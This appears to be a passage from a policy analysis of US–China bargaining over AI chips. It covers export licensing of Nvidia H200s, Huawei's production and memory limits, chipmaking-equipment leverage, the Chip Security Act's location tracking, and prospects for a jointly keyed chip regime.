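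A secret factory is less likely than extra production at a known one. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a covert factory for leading AI chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. Satellites can track the construction of a large plant but cannot show which chips it makes, so the greater risk is a known plant that outsiders wrongly believe makes something else.

Nuclear inspectors have made a similar mistake. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, early IAEA safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In every known case, the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. Intelligence agencies found some of the sites inspectors had missed. Aarne and Petrie expect them to do the same for AI by looking for front companies and changes in what leading researchers do.

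Employees may be the best source of information about a factory. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work for claims about chip production. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these methods would be, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Diverting 100,000 AI chips would involve staff at a foundry, a memory maker and a packaging firm, so many people would have to keep the secret. But American investigators could not interview staff freely in China, and an employee who contacted a foreign government would risk a long prison sentence.

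Secretly made chips also have to run somewhere. If the 100,000 secret Ascends were all at one site, it would hold 50,000 H100-equivalents, and intelligence agencies could probably locate a site a fifth that size. But *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could stay hidden if they were deliberately concealed.

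## How falling reliance on Nvidia changes bargaining power

Putting keys in Huawei's Ascend chips, taps in Chinese data centres and inspectors inside SMIC would all require Beijing's consent, and Washington would probably have to offer something in return, most obviously American AI chips. Each side's bargaining power depends on what it and the other side would lose if the talks failed. Nvidia's shrinking share of the Chinese market suggests that the offer of chips is losing value, but market share measures only what Chinese companies have bought.

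### What China loses by refusing

One side's leverage is what the other side would lose without a deal. Suppose China could have 10 units of computing power if it accepted American terms and imported chips, and 2 units without imports. It would lose 8 units by refusing. If Chinese factories raised their output to 6 units while the total with imports stayed at 10, China would lose only 4 by refusing, and Washington would have half as much leverage.

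But American chips improve too. If the newer ones would raise the total to 30, China would lose 24 by refusing, three times as much as at the start, even though its own output has also tripled. All of these numbers are invented.

| | Total with imports | Total without | Cost of refusing | Ratio of the two totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Chinese output grows | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1.7 |
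| American chips improve as well | 30 | 6 | 24 | 5 |

In the last row, China might be buying no American chips. Nvidia's market share would then be zero, but access to its chips would still be worth 24 units. Conversely, a supplier with a large share has little leverage if a rival can replace it within weeks.

Washington may not have three times as much leverage with 24 units as with 8, because developers usually need several times more computing power for each clear improvement in a model. The ratio may be the better measure, and by that measure American leverage has only returned to its starting point.

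The total without imports includes every alternative to legal purchases, such as smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tried to stop the rentals. It now requires licences to ship advanced American chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If the rule works, China will have fewer chips to fall back on and American leverage will grow, even if Nvidia sells nothing more in China.

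### Who needed the H20 and the H200

The United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. China's regulator then summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, and the authorities steered buyers away from the chip, which suggests that Beijing did not badly need it. But the H20 was a weak test of China's needs. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200, the next chip Nvidia offered China, is six times as powerful.

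The Trump administration agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Commerce Department issued the licensing rule on 13 January 2026. According to Tang and Tran, exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to users in the United States. The chips also had to pass through an American testing laboratory, which let the government collect a 25% tariff on them.

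A seller sets terms like those when it expects eager buyers. Tang and Tran report that some researchers estimated the rule would let Chinese companies buy just under 1 million H200s. American data centres are already retiring their H200s, so a cap tied to American purchases was unlikely to rise much.

By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) takes the approval figures from licensing records that a Republican committee chairman released.

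If all the Nvidia chips licensed for sale to China were H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, they would have provided about 880,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in the whole of 2026. Chinese makers together will produce about 1.1 million that year, so China could have added nearly 2 million with the licensed chips. By refusing them, it gave up about 44% of that total.

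Beijing refused nearly all of the H200s. Around the middle of the year, Huang told shareholders that Nvidia had yet to earn any revenue from H200s in China and did not know whether Beijing would let any in, the Los Angeles Times reported. The small shipments that followed brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. At an illustrative price of $25,000 a chip, even 1% of the latest quarter's data-centre revenue would pay for about 43,000 H200s. Nvidia has since halted the shipments.

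US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the low sales in November to "a paucity of orders" from a country trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But about 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, so a lack of interest among Chinese companies can hardly be the whole explanation.

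Beijing also has less direct ways to limit imports. Tang and Tran cite reports that officials warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless strictly necessary and approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips in a "70:30" ratio. If that means 70 Chinese chips for every 30 foreign ones, and the foreign ones are H200s, imports could provide about 42% of the computing power these buyers add. The same ratio would limit keyed chips if Beijing applied it to them.

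Chinese companies seem to need Nvidia more than their government does. A developer without enough chips may lose customers this year, but the officials who would negotiate a shared key regime with Washington can accept slower progress now in return for a stronger domestic industry later.

Nvidia has also managed well without China. Its revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. It expected $130 billion in the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). At the assumed $25,000 each, 880,000 H200s would have brought in $22 billion, or about 5% of its revenue for the fiscal year. The actual loss would be smaller, because Nvidia could use the memory and factory capacity for chips it sells elsewhere.

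### What controls and sales did to American leverage

Huang argues that export controls handed the Chinese market to Huawei. He says Nvidia had about 95% of it before the controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. The controls did give Huawei customers, since developers who could not buy Nvidia's best chips had a reason to put up with slower ones and difficult software. But when Washington relaxed the controls, Beijing did not let Nvidia back in. Brady Wang of Counterpoint expects China to pursue self-sufficiency whether or not Nvidia can sell there. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines have also limited Huawei's production, so counting only the customers it gained overstates how much the controls helped it.

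Huang's argument is about Nvidia's market share, and Washington's leverage may have fallen less than that share. The 880,000 licensed chips were H200s or roughly comparable models. The same number of B300s, which Washington does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, would have provided about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, twice China's own output in 2026. The most valuable thing Washington could offer China is therefore permission to buy these more powerful chips. CNA reports that President Trump has suggested China might be able to buy chips of the B300's generation, called Blackwell, in two or three years, once better ones have replaced them.

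Tang and Tran criticise the H200 decision, arguing that the sales would help Chinese developers train advanced models in the short term without keeping them on American chips in the long term. China could use the H200s while it expanded its own factories. The short-term benefit is easy to accept, given how much computing power was on offer. I am less sure that developers would later move off American chips, because Beijing evidently fears becoming dependent on them.

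Tang and Tran themselves note that companies find it costly to move away from foreign chips and the software written for them, and that Beijing wants to avoid this dependence. Chinese officials would have less reason to ration foreign chips if the sales didn't create it. But rationing lets them admit enough chips to relieve a shortage without making Chinese developers rely on Nvidia again.

Tang and Tran also see Beijing's power to refuse imports as leverage in itself. That leverage works only against a government that wants to sell. The Trump administration hoped to collect its tariff and keep Chinese developers on American technology, and Beijing could deny it both by refusing imports. Refusal would not threaten members of Congress who want to stop the sales altogether.

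A shared key regime would make China's power to refuse Nvidia chips much more valuable. Washington could learn nothing from keyed chips if Beijing kept them out of China, so Beijing could ask for concessions in return for admitting them. This might surprise American negotiators who expected China to make concessions to get the chips.

Washington's policy changes further weaken its offer. Within 20 months, it stopped H20 sales, allowed them again, approved the more powerful H200 and then tightened the rules on rented chips. A Chinese company planning a data centre that will run for years cannot count on American supplies, and its government will discount any promise of them.

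### Memory and chipmaking machines

HBM is Huawei's most serious shortage, so an offer of memory might interest Beijing more than an offer of H200s. Buying memory would also fit China's industrial policy, because Huawei would make the finished chips.

This offer will probably lose value quickly. Suppose Washington arranged for Huawei to buy 1 million stacks of HBM. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 125,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese-made HBM supports only about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, so the purchase would add more than 80%. Epoch AI expects Chinese-made HBM to support about 1 million H100-equivalents by 2028, when the same purchase would add 10%. Newer Ascends may get more computing power from each stack, which would make the 2028 percentage somewhat higher, but the offer would still lose most of its value in two years if CXMT expands as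 expected.

Memory is also hard for Washington to give away because it is scarce. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, mainly because of multiyear deals for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). American companies would object if Washington directed memory to Huawei. South Korean companies make most of the memory, so Seoul would also have to agree.

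Leverage from chipmaking machines should last longer than leverage from memory. SMIC still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, and copying them is probably harder than improving the yield of memory CXMT already makes.

Chipmaking machines also need regular maintenance, which a supplier can withdraw. If China left an agreement, it would keep any memory it had already bought, but a factory that lost its service engineers might gradually produce less. Maintenance therefore resembles an operating licence that needs renewal, but it requires no key inside a chip.

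The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would use this dependence by pressing American allies to restrict sales and maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment destined for China (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan would be among the main companies affected. The bill's supporters argue that the restrictions would make it harder for China to develop AI chips that compete with Nvidia's.

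Washington can bargain with a restriction only if it can lift it when China gives something in return. If Congress fixed the equipment controls in law and left the president little discretion, the controls might slow Huawei down but would be difficult to trade for inspections or keyed Ascends.

Beijing could also retaliate. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that measures like the MATCH Act are likely to be "a pretty big red line for China". In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and a month later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both governments then shelved their measures under a truce. If talks failed, the United States would therefore also lose access to materials that have nothing to do with Nvidia, and China's leverage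 from them doesn't depend on how many Ascend chips it can make.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may also pass the Chip Security Act, which, according to Shepardson and colleagues, would make chipmakers track the location of exported advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users. The bill targets smuggling, so it would mostly affect chips that are sold to other countries but might end up in China.

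*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would also count, so the department could meet this requirement without changing the chips. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a smuggler could prepare for periodic audits and recommends random or short-notice inspections like those at nuclear sites.

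Tang and Tran report that early versions of the location checks can place a chip only to within a few hundred miles. They could detect that a chip had moved from Singapore to Shanghai, but not from a company in Beijing to a military laboratory across the city. Nvidia has developed software that shows which country a chip is in, but it appears to work only on Blackwell chips. The H200, the most advanced chip that Washington lets China buy, belongs to the previous generation.

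The bill's supporters say it forbids backdoors and kill switches. If the final text keeps that ban, the bill would fit a shared regime in which chips only report on themselves. Expiring operating licences would be harder to reconcile with the ban, and Congress might have to write an exception. The bill also gives the United States sole control, so Beijing could not block later changes to the tracking firmware by withholding a signature.

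Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the tracking is practical. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association calls the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking was technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

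As of 3 December 2026, the bill had not become law. Its best chance was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The House passed its version in July by 219 votes to 206, after the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In November, lawmakers circulated possible additions to the final text, including parts of the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. They also considered an updated AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, Lau and colleagues report.

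Support had grown after The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a businesswoman close to Huang a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump intervened. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

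Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the bills would pass as high as 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). His estimate covers the whole group of bills, so it is weak evidence of whether the Chip Security Act in particular will pass.

### Whether tracking would speed up Chinese substitution

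Opponents of the bill compare it with Congress's 1998 decision to place commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. That decision followed reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American controls. The Townhall article is by a former congressman who voted for the satellite rules and now thinks they damaged the American satellite industry. He fears that chip buyers will react the same way.

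Tang and Tran argue that each extra layer of monitoring gives Chinese buyers another reason to prefer domestic chips, which shortens how long American suppliers will have any influence over them.

A new requirement would probably have little effect within China, because Beijing is already replacing Nvidia chips as fast as its factories allow. It turned away hundreds of thousands of H200s even though Nvidia's location software doesn't cover them. If the requirement made American chips less attractive, Chinese factories still couldn't produce many more Ascends, at least until they get more memory.

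The satellite comparison is more worrying when applied to other countries. A buyer in Southeast Asia that dislikes American tracking has few alternatives today because Huawei exports so little. If Huawei has chips to spare by 2028 or 2030, that buyer could choose Ascends, and a regime based on American chips could then govern a smaller share of the world's computing power. Joint control might reduce the political objection, but buyers would still object to being tracked.

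### The US–China AI dialogue

The two governments began to talk about AI in 2026. Their negotiators discussed it in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

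On 10 November, Bessent said each government would use the channel to alert the other to serious AI incidents. He also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could help each country make its own models safer, but it would not let either confirm what the other was training.

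Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Published accounts of the meeting do not mention a way to check this. According to CNA, chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or China's official summary, though the leaders may have discussed them privately. There is also no public sign that they discussed joint keys or data centre inspections.

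Trump's and Xi's public statements leave some room for further talks. Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that the Nvidia scandal had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety, because Chinese officials no longer knew whom in Washington they could deal with.

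Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. By then Democrats will control both houses of Congress, and their leaders have called for tighter chip controls.

### Buying a regime or restraining both sides

A shared key regime could rest on either of two bargains. Washington could sell chips, memory or machines to China in return for China accepting the keys. Or each country could accept limits on itself in order to limit the other, with no sale involved.

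Falling reliance on Nvidia weakens the first bargain. Suppose Beijing considers the loss of freedom from accepting keys as bad as losing 5 units of computing power. It would accept if refusing meant losing 8 units, but refuse once growing domestic output had cut that loss to 4. An offer of better chips, worth 24 units, would persuade it to accept again, but Washington would have to sell the chips it most wants to withhold.

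If China joins the regime in exchange for chips, it could also leave once it has them and lose only future deliveries, so Washington would have to keep offering something China still needed. Licences that expire would let Washington threaten to cut off chips it had already delivered, but they are also the kind of control Beijing is least likely to accept.

China and the United States could agree to mutual restraint even if China needed nothing from Nvidia. In their 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up weapons because the other did, though neither supplied the other. As China's own computing power grows, its restraint becomes more valuable to Washington, because an unrestrained China could do more. But China would also give up more by accepting limits, and the agreement would have to cover Ascend chips from the start.

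The two bargains can work against each other. If Washington had traded 880,000 ordinary H200s for restraint, it would have nearly doubled the computing power that China could add in 2026, all of it unkeyed. Supplying keyed chips instead would avoid some of that problem, although China could still move everyday work onto them and free its Ascends for training.

Neither government showed much support for either bargain at the end of 2026. Beijing was turning away the chips Washington was willing to sell. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent argued in November that American developers needed to keep their lead. A government with those views might exchange warnings about accidents with China, but it would need a much stronger reason to let Beijing help decide what American chips can do.
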